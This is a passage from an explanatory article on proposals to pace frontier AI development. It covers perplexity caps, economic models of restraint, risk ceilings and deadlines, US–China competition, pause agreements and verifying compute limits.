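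Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A cap on pretraining would push developers to rely more on that later stage, which has its own alignment problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that developers could use the time to find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

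Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and an AI event four years away would instead be almost eight years away. The delay would probably be shorter, because developers would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict.

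Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and perplexity looks lower. Measuring the loss per character on a shared text would mostly solve this. Cheating is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but still predict ordinary text badly. They conclude that a cap would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing. Pachocki had also proposed combining perplexity with other measures, so the two companies disagree more about how much perplexity alone can achieve than about whether a limit is needed.

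### Restraint as an option to stop

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who does not know whether a technology is safe. People learn about its safety both by scaling it up and by waiting, but they cannot scale it back down. The company developing the technology may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harm or gains more from success than society does.

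The regulator sets a cap on the technology's scale in each period and revises it as evidence arrives. The company may not exceed the cap and pays nothing if it stays below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. Within the model, this policy gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's. It is also the only such policy the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

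Going slowly has value because it keeps open the option to stop. Suppose a technology brings a gain of 20 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, with a 10% chance of danger. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Now suppose waiting a year reduces the gain or loss by a tenth but reveals whether the technology is safe. Waiting, then releasing it only if it is safe, is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 20 = 16.2, about twice as much. If the year reveals nothing, waiting is worth only 7.2, less than releasing at once.

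So a delay without learning or preparation can be worse than no delay. Amodei makes this argument against the pause proposed in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argues that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project wants companies to start by reserving 5 to 20% of their computing power for safety research, so that the rules are tested before anyone needs them urgently.

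Some preparation makes sense even for people who doubt that AI will soon transform its own development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but are less sure how much it would speed up AI progress. Their organisation, the Institute for Progress, recommends that the United States and China jointly prepare guidelines and ways to verify limits. This would make a later agreement quicker to reach without committing either country to one.

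Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof covers one company under one regulator who can enforce the cap. It does not cover a rival abroad or establish what pace is too fast.

### Risk ceilings and deadlines

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can promise both to keep the danger low and to keep the delay short. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes the monthly hazard of catastrophe as

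λ = (*h* + *kv*)e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the danger of having the current model in use, *v* the speed at which capability rises, *k* the danger per unit of new capability, and *S* the accumulated safety knowledge. Halving the speed halves *kv* but doubles the number of months, so the total danger from new capabilities stays the same while the danger from existing models lasts longer. In this model, slowing down reduces the total risk only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime.

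In an example by the AI Futures Project, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing top experts in nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the example, the government caps the risk of catastrophe at roughly 1% a month and allows at most 12 months of delay, about the time a rival would need to catch up.

Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work would take about 17 of the company's 30 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

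The most workable plan in the model is to do safety research first and then develop AI at the original speed. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's wait, a company can repeat its original research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

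Under this plan, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version of the plan with the smallest loss reduces that value by only 4.1%. The loss could matter a great deal, since Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and people would die if those cures were delayed. But a slowdown need not take away existing models, and the AI Futures Project's second option reserves most computing power for customers.

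The 75% and 8% are illustrations, not forecasts. The more useful result is that a regulator who fixes either the limit on danger or the length of the delay leaves the other uncertain. Promising both means assuming that safety research will be productive enough to meet the limit in time.

### Rivals and growing stocks of chips

An American slowdown could let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could slow down for part of that year, use the time to protect its models from theft, and then speed up again.

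*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses these estimates in a model of two countries, so its results are not independent evidence for them. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower keeps racing, an American cap on monthly risk, or an American rule that only older models may do AI research, could raise the world's total risk while lowering the risk from the leader's own AI. Both rules slow the leader most at the end, when AI is very capable and the follower can catch up.

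A longer slowdown therefore needs an agreement. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it five years later.

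Gan finds that such a pause becomes harder to sustain with time. Each country can secretly resume development, and the other needs enough warning to respond. At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would take 12 months to catch up. Chips keep accumulating, so after two years it would take less than six. The shorter the warning, the more monitoring each country has to pay for, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth:

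| Conditions | Month until which both countries gain from the pause |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Each of these periods is far shorter than the 60 months in Plan A, though governments could combine the improvements. Their exact lengths depend on invented national payoffs and on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months. Slower growth would give an agreement more time.

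Unused chips also make the end of a pause dangerous. If computing power doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, and the collapse of an agreement would release it all at once. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder". In Plan A, it proposes an arrangement that would let each country make sure the other's chips were destroyed if the agreement failed. Limiting chip production would address the problem earlier, but it would also deprive customers of computing power. Growing computing power therefore helps in Gan's first model, because it frees capacity for safety research, but is a threat in the second because it helps anyone who cheats.

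### Verifying a limit

Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, which are large and use a lot of electricity. But the same chips can serve customers or train a new model, so inspectors also must know what the chips are doing. In Plan A, each country declares its computing power and trains models only in data centres that inspectors audit.

The AI Futures Project thinks that within one country, auditors with the same access as employees would be enough, backed by penalties and protection for whistleblowers. The auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since many projects do both. The group would therefore make companies publish whatever they do with the computing power reserved for safety, so a company that used it to improve its models would be sharing the results with its competitors. Because full publication could discourage companies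 from using their best methods in safety research, auditors would allow some exceptions.

Governments are harder to check than companies because they can tamper with equipment or hide whole data centres. Devices that monitor the traffic between chips could show whether a data centre was training a model or only answering customers' questions. Engineers could also modify data centres so that they could run models but not train them. Both methods need development before negotiators can rely on them.

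The same political problem arose in nuclear arms control, where the superpowers did not agree to inspections of missile bases until 42 years after the Franck Report. Inspections can reveal secrets as well as violations, a drawback that Gan's model leaves out. The United States and China plan a smaller step, a hotline to report AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. The AI Futures Project warns that if the two countries wanted a pause before better tools were ready, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips.
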